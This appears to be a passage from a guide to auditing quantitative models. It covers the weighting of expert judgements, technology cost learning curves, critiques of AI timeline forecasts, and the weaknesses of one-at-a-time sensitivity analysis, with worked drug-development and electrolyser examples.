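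Many published models use a looser method. *Regional impacts on decarbonisation under evolving financing conditions for energy technologies* (Frilingou, Van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) draws on an online workshop held in October 2023 for its estimates of the future cost of capital for power plants around the world. Twenty policymakers, finance executives and representatives of non-governmental organisations discussed the uncertainties and then filled in a survey. They expected the cost of capital to rise substantially for fossil fuels and nuclear power and to fall moderately for renewables. An auditor would also want each person's answers from before the discussion, and would ask how many of the 20 had experience of financing a nuclear plant.

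### Whether weighting by test performance beats equal weights

The largest body of evidence comes from Cooke's own group. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's questions and scored the weighted judgements on the rest, repeating this over the possible splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two were equally good, the chance of a result that lopsided would be about two in ten million.

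They also tested whether some experts are consistently better than others or were just lucky. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel and compared the shuffled panels with the real ones. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance would explain, so some experts do seem to have lasting skill on which weights can be based.

These comparisons score each method by the product of calibration and informativeness, which Cooke's method also uses to set its weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* argues that this may automatically favour Cooke's method. It also criticises an early comparison for scoring the weights on the same questions used to set them. Using separate questions to set and score the weights solves the second problem but not the first. On new questions, performance weights were slightly worse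 calibrated than equal weights (0.43 against 0.54, where a perfect assessor averages 0.5) but scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower. A user who worries more about missing an extreme than about having a wide range might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Cooke and colleagues' comparison of single-number predictions is less open to this objection, because neither score rewards a median for being close to the truth. Their benchmark was the average of the experts' medians. Its errors were typically 1.46 times as large as those from merging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from merging them with performance weights. They call the latter a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 means errors about 39% smaller. Most of that improvement came from merging whole distributions, since switching from equal to performance weights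 cut the error by only about another 12%.

An auditor should first check whether the experts' percentiles were averaged. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that neither expert believes. Averaging the probabilities instead spreads the result between 0 and 11. Averaging medians can also mislead. Cooke and colleagues describe 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of the merged distributions were close to the true figure of 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' single-number forecasts occasionally contain errors so large that their average may never settle on a stable value, however many experts are added.

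Evidence from outside Cooke's group is more mixed. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports a simulation with eight experts, 20 test questions and 40 new questions. With the optimised cut-off, almost all the weight went to one or two experts, and the combined forecast gained little or nothing over equal weights. Without it, the forecasts scored 13% to 19% better than equal weights. Because the experts were simulated, the programmer set the differences in their skill. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) covers forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States. Performance weights made little difference for cases. For deaths, they improved the combined forecasts of computer models and worsened those of human forecasters. The pattern reversed when the researchers filled in missing forecasts differently.

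For a new technology, giving each expert's whole distribution equal weight seems the sensible default. Performance weights, without the optimised cut-off, are worth trying if there are 20 or more test questions close to the subject. Even then, skill at recalling or predicting near-term figures may not carry over to costs in 2040.

### Two methods and six doctors

Health agencies rarely get conditions as good as that. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* (Grigore, Peters and colleagues, 2016) started from a British model that compared two hormone treatments for advanced prostate cancer. One treatment causes an initial surge of testosterone that can lead to spinal cord compression. The model needed the share of those cases that end in paralysis, and nobody had data. The original modellers had treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely,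 which gives a mean of 0.5.

The researchers invited 27 urologists and oncologists. Seven gave interviews, averaging 28 minutes, and six finished the task. Each answered by two methods. In the histogram method, the doctor places 20 crosses on a chart, with more crosses where the true value seems likelier. In the hybrid method, the doctor gives the lowest, highest and most likely values, and then a probability for each of four intervals between them. The seventh doctor gave up on the histogram, saying, "It can't be done with 20 crosses!"

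To limit anchoring, Grigore and colleagues randomised the order of the methods and asked about something else in between. This is better than the thymus comparison, where the histogram always came first and could influence the second set of answers. But these steps can't do much, because doctors remember the answers they have just given.

With equal weights, the average estimate was 0.10 by the histogram method and 0.14 by the hybrid method. Weights based on a single test question changed these averages to 0.09 and 0.19. In the histogram version, more than 90% of the weight went to two doctors who had given opposite answers to the main question. One question can't measure calibration, so the weights depended mainly on whose answer happened to fall near the published figure. Grigore and colleagues describe similar problems in other health research. In a haemophilia study, weighting would have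 left only two of 18 experts with any influence. In another, the expert with the largest weight had given an answer implying that treatment makes the disease worse.

The choice of method did not affect the decision. The treatment cost between £162,600 and £175,500 for each extra year of healthy life, far above the limit of £20,000 to £30,000, and the estimate from the original model was already about £134,000. In a closer case, the gap between 0.09 and 0.19 might well matter. The researchers also report that expert opinion cut the uncertainty in the decision by 74% to 86%. Much of that reduction was inevitable once they replaced "anything from 0 to 1" with a narrower curve, and it is a real gain only if the six doctors gave wide enough ranges.

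### Asking experts to rate complexity instead of cost

Experts who are poor at predicting costs may still know a lot about how a machine works. In *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture*, Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2024) split a machine into components and have experts rate each component's design complexity and how much builders must customise it for each site. They then assign each component the range of learning rates seen in mature technologies with similar ratings. Simple, standardised parts, such as solar panels, get higher rates than complex, site-specific ones.

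For a plant that captures carbon dioxide with a liquid solvent, the estimated cost is $341 per tonne once the industry can remove a billion tonnes a year, with a 90% range of $226 to $544. For a newer process that uses calcium oxide, the estimate is $371, with a much wider range of $230 to $835.

Sievert and colleagues checked the method on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, whose cost histories are known. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) reports that the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, and better support than most expert forecasts have. But wide ranges make overlap easier to achieve, the check covered only three technologies, and everyone who rates solar panels today knows how their price fell. Two of the three people reporting the check also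 helped to devise the method.

Mueller and colleagues applied the idea to geothermal power. Among 206 existing plants with known costs, they found a learning rate of −20%, meaning that costs rose as the industry grew. Eleven experts then rated two newer designs that don't depend on natural underground water. Both came out as slightly more complex than existing plants and needing about as much customising. Mueller and colleagues concluded that rapid cost falls worldwide are unlikely. By contrast, the International Energy Agency, which had used experts' direct judgements of cost, projected falls of up to 80% by 2035. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) found in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* that statistical models beat experts' direct forecasts of energy costs, which is consistent with Mueller and colleagues' scepticism.

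The experts in the geothermal study rated each design against reference technologies that the researchers had supplied. The researchers were anchoring the ratings deliberately, which has the advantage of giving every expert the same starting point.

### When modellers set the values themselves

Many modellers choose the numbers themselves without consulting outside experts. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, does this and is unusually open about it. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder, defined as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

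Their simplest model has three parameters. The first is the present speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. The others are the time it takes for the excess (the speed-up minus one) to double, and the speed-up at the milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo's central values, from August 2026, came about like this:

| Parameter | Value | Evidence | Final adjustment |
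| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present speed-up | 2x | 1.04x to 1.2x in a study by the evaluation group METR, 4x in a survey of Anthropic's staff, and 1.7x in a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt | Kokotajlo weighed these up without a stated formula |
| Doubling time of the excess | 5 months | Staff surveys at Anthropic, which went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months | Kokotajlo lengthened it, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt |
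| Speed-up at the milestone | 20x | 32x in the project's larger model | The authors lowered it because companies can also use AI on coding tasks that it does less efficiently than humans |

The formula is:

months to milestone = doubling time × log₂(excess at the milestone ÷ present excess)

The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that takes about 21 months, until May 2028. Kokotajlo regards 1.04x as something like a lower bound for the present speed-up, since METR thought that people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join its study. With 1.04x, the excess starts at 0.04 and needs 8.9 doublings, which take about 44 months, until spring 2030.

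The evidence for the first two parameters overlaps. Anthropic's staff surveys help to set the present speed-up and are the main evidence for the doubling time. The reported excess rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. The authors corrected this doubling time to about 3.5 months because the latest survey followed an unusually strong model. They admit that staff probably exaggerate, but argue that this matters only if the exaggeration is growing. This is sound if staff always overstate the excess by the same factor, because the overstated excess then doubles as fast as the true one. But enthusiasm could easily have grown over those seven months.

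Kokotajlo's estimate of five months already reflects some of Lifland's opinion, so agreement between them on this number is weak confirmation. Cooke's method, SHELF and IDEA all try to avoid this effect of deference by collecting private answers first. The auditor would want Kokotajlo's figure from before he adjusted it, and the reasons behind the "subjective sense" of the people he deferred to.

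The authors also write that they may have favoured their existing views without realising it, and that they did their best not to look at results while choosing values. The one exception they name is that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his own values for the speed-up. Few modellers disclose this kind of information, and an auditor can use it to identify which numbers to treat with more caution.

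Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of coding tasks that AI can finish, gave him similar dates. He says he guessed the parameters without working out the answers in his head. But he chose the inputs to all three methods with a settled view of the date, and could have steered them towards it without doing any arithmetic. His colleagues had the same evidence but reached later dates. After adjusting for what the models leave out, Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

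## Looking for guesses built into the equations

Kokotajlo's estimate of 21 months to Automated Coder came from three listed numbers and an unlisted assumption that each doubling of the excess speed-up takes the same five months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the same three numbers would give 18 months. The difference is small because he needs only about four doublings, but it would grow quickly with more doublings. An inventory of parameters would miss this assumption because it is built into the form of the equation.

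Caps, floors and missing terms are structural assumptions too. To find them, an auditor writes out the equation, which modellers often describe only in words, and tests it with extreme inputs. In the small energy model, for example, removing the minimum cost would let the calculated cost of a $1,000 device fall to $1.50 after forty doublings of production at a 15% learning rate, which is probably less than its materials cost. The auditor also compares the code with the write-up, runs the model backwards to see whether it gives sensible values for the past, and fits an alternative equation to the same data.

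### A curve with a fixed end date

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) supported it with *Timelines Forecast*, which estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of their two models extends a trend in AI's time horizon, the length of the coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half, and Lifland thought it would need a horizon of ten years.

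The AI 2027 timelines forecast gave 40–45% of the weight to a variant in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The write-up described this rule without an equation, so titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, derived one in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025).

Let T be the first doubling time and a the shrink rate, so that each doubling lasts (1 − a) times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is:

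S = T + T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … + T(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying by (1 − a) moves every term one place along:

(1 − a)S = T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … + T(1 − a)ⁿ

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels everything except one term at each end:

aS = T − T(1 − a)ⁿ, so S = T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) ÷ a

As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and S approaches T ÷ a. With T at 4.5 months and a at 10%, the limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite in about January 2029. This limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the target. They only determine how many doublings the AI needs, and past a certain point extra doublings take almost no time. When titotal put 2030 into the formula, the result was a complex number, because the curve has no real value after its end date.

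The table shows the waits for different shrink rates, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Shrink rate | Horizon becomes infinite after | Months to Jurkovic's target | Months to Lifland's target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | never | 45 | 73 |
| 5% | 90 months | 36 | 51 |
| 10% | 45 months | 29 | 37 |
| 20% | 22.5 months | 20 | 22 |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. The longer target adds 28 months if every doubling takes the same time, but only eight if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With that shrinkage, the forecasters' disagreement about what a superhuman coder needs has little effect on the date.

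The time until the end date is T ÷ a, where T is the first doubling time and a is the shrink rate, so halving a delays the end date exactly as much as doubling T. As titotal points out, Lifland and Jurkovic gave the first doubling time an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months but gave the shrink rate no range. They also gave the starting horizon no range and didn't explain why they chose a shrink rate of 10%.

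These waits leave out another part of the model, which brings the date forward because AI helps with AI research.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user tried the absurd-input test on the code, and titotal reported the result. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because more than half of the simulated futures used other curves.

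The formula explains why the peak hardly moved. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds about 36 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they would add over 13 years, but because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they lengthen the wait for Lifland's target only from 37 months to just under 45.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* derives the same limit but rejects the test. It argues that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Under this rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

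This is a good defence of the idea, but the code didn't contain the rule, so a user who changed only the starting horizon got a wrong answer with no warning. The defence is probably right, though, that realistic uncertainty about the start matters little. If the true horizon had been 7.5 minutes, Lifland's target would have moved by less than a month, or by five months with the longer first doubling. Changing the shrink rate from 10% to 5% moves it by 14 months.

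### Where the code and the write-up differed

The "exponential" variant of the model was supposed to have a constant doubling time, but its growth also sped up because the code added the effect of AI helping with research to every variant. The label has since been corrected.

Their second and preferred model began with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which they expected AI to reach a score of 1.5, matching the best human. In the write-up, they fitted a logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, to past scores. The code instead used dates that each forecaster had chosen. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the fitted curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. The authors reply that they had published these dates and their reasons for adjusting the fit, but they agree that the write-up was unclear.

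The logistic curve also needed a cap, which they guessed at 2.0. They reported that moving it by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year. But every cap they tried was above 1.5, and with a cap of 1.4 AI would never reach the target. When titotal fitted the cap to the data, it came out close to the scores AI already had. The authors reasonably reject that cap of about 0.5, since reference solutions score 1.0. There were too few data to locate the cap, so they had to guess it, but they tested only values that gave similar dates.

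Running the model backwards exposed a mistake. The code estimated how much AI was speeding up research at each point between the present, when the speed-up was 1.1, and the arrival of a superhuman coder, when Lifland put it at 8.5. When titotal extended the calculation back to 2022, it gave a speed-up of about 0.6, which would mean AI had been slowing research down.

Lifland had meant to interpolate the excess (the speed-up minus one), but the code interpolated the whole speed-up. Halfway to the milestone, the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1, while the intended formula gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. Correcting the line pushed the median date back by nine months.

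The graph that the authors used to publicise the forecast didn't match the model either. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%, and the curve didn't come from the model. The authors later found that a bug had also given the curve a different shape from the one described in the caption.

### Other curves through the same points

When METR had only 11 data points, titotal tried fitting other equations to them. These included the shrinking-doublings formula and a curve that speeds up more gently, each with three fitted parameters. Both fitted the past data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

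titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend, in some cases by arguing that certain data points don't count:

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's target | Reaches Lifland's target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doublings shrink by 20% each | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's curve, with Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doubling at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| The gentler rival curve | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
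| Constant doubling at the longer-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorses none of them, and the authors say they like this part of the critique. A good fit to the past could not show which curve was right, so the choice depended on arguments about how AI improves until later measurements could rule some of the curves out.

The best argument for a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date comes from METR's researchers. If AI can eventually do every task that human experts can, however long, then its horizon is infinite. A horizon that keeps doubling at a constant pace never becomes infinite, so the doublings must speed up at some point. titotal doubts that infinite horizons make sense. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that the doublings have already begun to speed up for software tasks with easily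 checked results, because an AI that notices its own mistakes can keep going.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show when the speedup starts or that each doubling shrinks by the same percentage. Lifland's own judgements suggest the percentage changes. He estimated how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, without looking at what his answers implied for the formula. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, and his comparison of weeks with years implied about 30%. He concluded that the formula speeds up too much at short horizons relative to long ones, but kept it because he found no better one that was equally simple.

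### What the authors changed

A May 2025 update gave the shrink rate a range and let the acceleration begin later in some simulations. The group also paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. It reported that fixing all the problems the two critics had identified, and a few it found itself, moved the median date with Lifland's values from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

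They kept the curve and would now give it more than 45% of the weight, with a shrink rate of about 8%. With the old first doubling time, that rate would move the end date from 45 months to 56.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the whole model. With Lifland's median values, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The authors attribute about one of the five years to new parameter values, another to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and the other three to changes in the equations. About one of those three came from adding the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which the old model had left out. About two came from a smaller estimated effect of AI on research before the milestone. The old estimate was higher partly because its equations implied that software never gets harder to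 improve, which the authors say they hadn't realised they were assuming.

The shape of the horizon curve still matters in the new model. At the time, replacing the curve with constant doublings delayed Kokotajlo's date for Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

### Whose production counts towards learning

To calculate doublings of production in the energy model, the modeller must decide which devices to count. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) shows how much this matters for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The main types are alkaline, with 22.6 gigawatts (GW) built by the end of 2024, and proton exchange membrane (PEM), with 1.1 GW.

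If the two types learn together, PEM starts from a base of 23.7 GW. If they learn separately, it starts from 1.1 GW and doubles much sooner. Atouife and Jenkins consider a case in which the world adds 100 GW, half of it PEM. A Western-made PEM stack, the core of the machine, costs $600 per kilowatt today. Their formula gives these later costs:

| Learning rate | Types learn together | Types learn separately |
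| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | $407 | $244 |
| 20% | $352 | $174 |
| 25% | $302 | $122 |

Even the slowest learning rate with separate learning gives a lower cost than the fastest rate with shared learning, so an audit that varied only the rate would miss the larger uncertainty, which is whether learning is shared or separate.

The gap widens for more ambitious targets. At a 20% learning rate, getting PEM stacks down to $100 takes 287 GW and $41 billion of spending if the types learn separately, but 6,180 GW and more than $890 billion if they learn together. A $300 target takes about $3 billion with separate learning. With shared learning, the study's text gives about $60 billion, but its formula gives $69 billion. An auditor can find small mismatches like this by redoing the calculation.

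For the rest of the plant, the modeler must also assume either that builders learn only from projects in their own region or that they learn from projects everywhere. For the United States in 2030, this choice changes the cost by about $215 per kilowatt. Together with the choice for stacks, it changes the cost of hydrogen by up to $0.75 per kilogram for a plant running half the time. Hydrogen made from natural gas costs about $1 per kilogram in the United States.

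Atouife and Jenkins think PEM and alkaline stacks probably share some learning, but not all of it. PEM stacks need platinum, iridium and specialised coating machinery, which alkaline stacks don't. Atouife and Jenkins also imagine a world that builds only alkaline electrolysers. With a shared learning curve, PEM would still get cheaper in that world, even though nobody had built a PEM factory.

Separate curves also have the odd effect of projecting a lower final cost for a technology that has been built less. If the world had built only 0.11 GW of PEM at the same $600 price, the same additions would bring the cost down to $84 instead of $174. The study doesn't examine where learning should start, which is probably as important as the learning rate for a new technology.

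A modeller can count part of one type's production towards the other's learning, rather than all or none of it. If each gigawatt of alkaline stacks counts as a tenth of a gigawatt of PEM experience, the 20% learning rate gives $239. The tenth is also a guess, but it is listed in the inventory, so an auditor can give it a range and vary it like any other parameter.

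## Varying one parameter at a time

The simplest way to test a guess on the list is to change it and leave every other parameter at its central value. This is one-at-a-time analysis, which health economists call one-way or univariate sensitivity analysis. The auditor runs the model with the parameter at the low end of its range, then at the high end, and resets it before moving on to the next. Six parameters take 13 runs, including one with everything at its central value. YHEC's *Univariate / one-way sensitivity analysis* (2016), a glossary entry from a British health economics consultancy, says the ends of the range should be plausible extremes, justified by a review of the evidence or, if there is little evidence, confirmed by a clinical expert.

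### The drug model with the wait included

The small drug model left out the cost of capital. To include it, the modeller multiplies each phase's cost by the growth it would have earned before approval:

cost per approval = sum over the phases of (cost of the phase ÷ chance of approval from the start of the phase) × (1 + cost of capital)^(years to approval)

Suppose the cost of capital is 11% a year, and approval comes 8, 6 and 3 years after the spending on phases 1, 2 and 3.

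| Phase | Cost per approval without the wait | Multiplier | Cost per approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $123m | 1.11^8 = 2.30 | $285m |
| 2 | $185m | 1.11^6 = 1.87 | $346m |
| 3 | $278m | 1.11^3 = 1.37 | $380m |
| Total | $586m | | $1,011m |

Next, the auditor gives six of the parameters a range and varies each one while holding the others fixed. Analysts usually show the results in a tornado diagram, a bar chart with the bars sorted from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom. The ranges here are illustrative, like the model's other numbers.

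```
Parameter           Range                     1,011 ($m)
Phase 2 success     0.2-0.4         853 ########|################ 1,326
Cost of capital     5-14%      752 #############|######## 1,170
Phase 3 success     0.5-0.7          866 #######|########## 1,213
Phase 3 cost        $100-200m         884 ######|###### 1,137
Phase 1 success     0.4-0.6               963 ##|#### 1,082
Regulator approves  0.85-0.95            958 ###|### 1,070
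```

The chart is good for finding mistakes. A higher success rate should always make an approved drug cheaper, so if the cost rises, the formula probably has an error. A parameter with no bar may not be connected to the result, for example because someone typed a number into a formula where there should be a cell reference. Setting the cost of capital to zero should reproduce the simpler model's $586m.

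The chart also shows the direction and rough size of each parameter's effect. Someone who knows nothing about drug development can see that phase 2 deserves more attention than the regulator's decision. But each bar records only two runs, so the chart doesn't show nonlinear effects. Cutting the probability of phase 2 success from 0.3 to 0.2 adds $315m, and cutting it again to 0.1 would add another $946m. If a result peaked in the middle of a parameter's range, the two ends could give the same answer and the bar would have no length.

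### What happens when two guesses are wrong together

In the top two bars, a phase 2 success rate of 0.2 raises the cost by $315m, and a cost of capital of 5% lowers it by $259m. Running the model with both changes gives $967m, which is below the starting figure. Adding the two separate effects to the starting figure would give $1,067m, slightly above it.

| Cost of capital | Phase 2 success 0.3 | Phase 2 success 0.2 |
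| --- | --- | --- |
| 11% | $1,011m | $1,326m |
| 5% | $752m | $967m |

The lower success rate means paying for 50% more candidates in phases 1 and 2. This adds $315m per approval at 11%, where those two phases cost $631m, but only $215m at 5%, where they cost $431m. The effect of one guess depends on the value of the other, which statisticians call an interaction, and no bar in the chart can show it.

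The longest bar also understates the total range, because several parameters can be wrong at once. An approval costs about $2,311m if all six parameters are at their unfavourable ends and about $418m if all are at their favourable ends, a spread of $1,893m, against $473m for the longest bar. The six bars add up to about $1,722m of that spread, and interactions between the parameters account for the rest. Six unfavourable values at once would be unlikely if the parameters were independent, but they may not be. A company that badly misjudges a disease could easily have low success rates in phases 2 and 3 and also need a larger final trial.

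### How much the method leaves untested

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, used geometry to argue that the problem gets worse very quickly as parameters are added. If every parameter's range is rescaled to length one, the possible combinations of two parameters fill a square, those of three a cube, and those of ten a ten-dimensional cube.

One-at-a-time analysis starts at the centre and moves at most half a unit in any one direction. It can reach the middle of a face but never a corner, so every point it tests lies within a sphere that just fits inside the cube. For an even number of parameters k, the sphere's share of the cube is:

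share = (π ÷ 4)^(k/2) ÷ (k/2)!

With ten parameters this is 0.785^5 ÷ 120, or about 0.0025.

| Parameters | Share of combinations inside the sphere |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 6 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

Varying one parameter at a time therefore misses at least 99.75% of the combinations of ten parameters. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, points out that even the remaining 0.25% overstates the coverage, because the tested points lie only on lines that cross inside the sphere.

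Saltelli (2016) compared this to "total blindness" about what the model does. That seems too strong, because the share of untested combinations doesn't measure how different their results would be. If a model is a weighted sum of its inputs, the cross describes it completely, however many parameters there are. The argument matters when parameters multiply or divide one another, as they do in all three small models, including the AI one, which multiplies twelve factors of ten by 1.8 years.

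### The 2019 review

*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) examines how common the problem is. The team searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 whose title, abstract or keywords mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty. They found about 6,000 and took the 20 most cited in each of 19 subject areas, reasoning that less-cited papers would be no more rigorous. After removing overlaps, they read 324 papers and kept 280, excluding 44 that had no real analysis or varied only a single parameter.

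For each paper, the reviewers recorded whether the modellers had varied parameters together or one at a time, and whether the model was linear. Varying one parameter at a time is adequate for a linear model, but the reviewers could confirm that the model was linear in only about 7% of cases.

Their main result is that 42% of the papers failed to explore the possible combinations properly. This figure can be reproduced from their summary table, which lists 215 analyses that varied one parameter at a time and 297 that varied parameters together, so the first group is 42% of the two combined. But the table counts a paper once for every subject area it belongs to, and the calculation leaves out papers whose method was unclear.

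In the review's 2017 preprint, the researchers also calculated the share of individual papers that were flawed. They found 57 papers that clearly used a one-at-a-time method on a nonlinear model, and 125 where either the method or the linearity was unclear. The safest figure to quote is 20%, which assumes that all the unclear papers are sound. The share rises to 37% if the unclear papers are excluded, and to 65% if they are counted as flawed for being unclear.

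These percentages describe only the methods used. The reviewers didn't rerun the models, so they can't say how many of the papers ranked their parameters wrongly, and "false" in the title goes further than the evidence. The breakdown by subject is probably more useful for an audit. One-at-a-time analyses slightly outnumbered the others in energy (15 to 14) and in medicine (30 to 26). Some medical papers varied all the parameters at once to get the total spread of the result, then went back to a tornado diagram to identify which parameter was responsible.

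### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Newer reviews of particular fields suggest little improvement. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) examined 131 papers that valued the option to delay, expand or abandon an investment. All of them mentioned sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords, so these modellers presumably cared about it more than most. Yet 66% varied one parameter at a time, 22% varied two at a time, and only four papers used a global method, which varies all the parameters together and divides the resulting spread among them. Two thirds of the papers tested between two and five inputs.

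Varying two parameters at a time would have caught the interaction in the drug model. But six parameters make 15 pairs, thirty make 435, and the auditor would still miss any effect that appears only when three parameters change together.

*Toward Sustainable Rare Earth Element Production* (Smerigan and Shi, 2025) reviews studies of recovering rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, from ores and from sources such as old magnets and coal ash. Most of the sensitivity analyses in these studies moved one parameter at a time, typically by 20% up and down. Only 3 of the 16 cost studies used global methods, which vary many parameters at once.

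### Why plus or minus 20% says little

Changing every parameter by the same percentage treats them all as equally uncertain, which was also the problem with the plus or minus 50% used on the TIMER energy model. Smerigan and Shi's own material shows that the errors modellers should worry about can be much larger than the 20% tested. Rare earth prices have fluctuated by up to 400% since 2010, and early estimates of a plant's capital cost are expected to be accurate only to within 35% or 50%.

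In the drug model, the uniform test changes the ranking completely. These are the lengths of the bars, to the nearest $10m:

| Parameter | With its own range | With plus or minus 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 2 success | $470m | $260m |
| Cost of capital | $420m | $220m |
| Phase 3 success | $350m | $420m |
| Phase 3 cost | $250m | $150m |
| Phase 1 success | $120m | $120m |
| Regulator approves | $110m | $420m |

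The regulator's decision moves from last place to joint first, although nothing about drug development has changed. Its central value is a probability of 0.9, so adding 20% gives 1.08, which is impossible, but a spreadsheet will still calculate the bar.

The uniform test measures only how strongly the formula responds to each input, which is useful for checking the arithmetic. To find out which guess matters most, the auditor needs a separate range for each parameter, and those ranges are often guesses too. If the cost of capital could reach 15% instead of 14%, its bar would be as long as the one for phase 2 success.

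### The case for keeping it

Modellers have good reasons to like the method. It needs few runs, only 61 for a model with 30 parameters, which matters because some large models take hours or days for each run. It is also easy to explain. If only one number changed, that number caused the difference, and a minister or a company board can follow the reasoning without any statistics. *The Application and Implications of Novel Deterministic Sensitivity Analysis Methods*, a health economics paper, accepts that classic versions can lead to wrong conclusions and that tornado diagrams sometimes mislead, but argues that single-parameter tests "remain important" for interpreting individual uncertainties.

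Saltelli and colleagues also list less flattering reasons for varying one parameter at a time. Modellers copy the methods of highly cited papers, and many lack the statistical training for anything else. Large models tend to crash when several inputs move far from their usual values, and modellers would rather avoid this, although a crash can help them find a bug. Varying the inputs together may also produce an embarrassingly wide range. The client who commissioned the drug model might be happier with a range of $752m to $1,326m than with one that goes past $2 billion.

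Computing time is a poor excuse for varying each parameter around only one baseline in the small models here, which a laptop can run thousands of times in a second. It is a better excuse for a model like FTT:Power, which simulates how 22 ways of generating and storing electricity spread through 71 regions. Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025), in *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, varied 30 of its inputs. They ran the model 500 times, trained a fast statistical approximation of it on the results, and used that to vary each input alone. They then repeated this with the other inputs fixed at different values.

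With no new climate policies, the most influential inputs included how long solar and wind projects take to build and how far the price they earn falls as their share of the market grows. The relative importance of the inputs changed with policies at full strength. In simulations that varied the remaining technical and economic inputs together, a steep fall in the price that solar and wind earn added 3.6 to 4.7 billion tonnes to median carbon dioxide emissions from electricity in 2050 under current policies, but only 0.6 to 2.3 billion under moderately stronger policies.

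An auditor with a slow model and little time can vary one parameter at a time from more than one starting point. Two tornado diagrams for the drug model, one at an 11% cost of capital and one at 5%, take 26 runs. The upper half of the phase 2 bar shrinks from $315m in the first diagram to $215m in the second, which shows that the phase 2 guess and the cost of capital interact.

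## Varying all the parameters together

The tornado diagram for the drug model tested 13 combinations of six guesses. A global sensitivity analysis tests hundreds or thousands, in six steps:

1. Give each parameter a range.
2. Give each range a shape, which sets how likely the values inside it are.
3. State which parameters tend to move together.
4. Draw combinations of values.
5. Run the model once for each combination.
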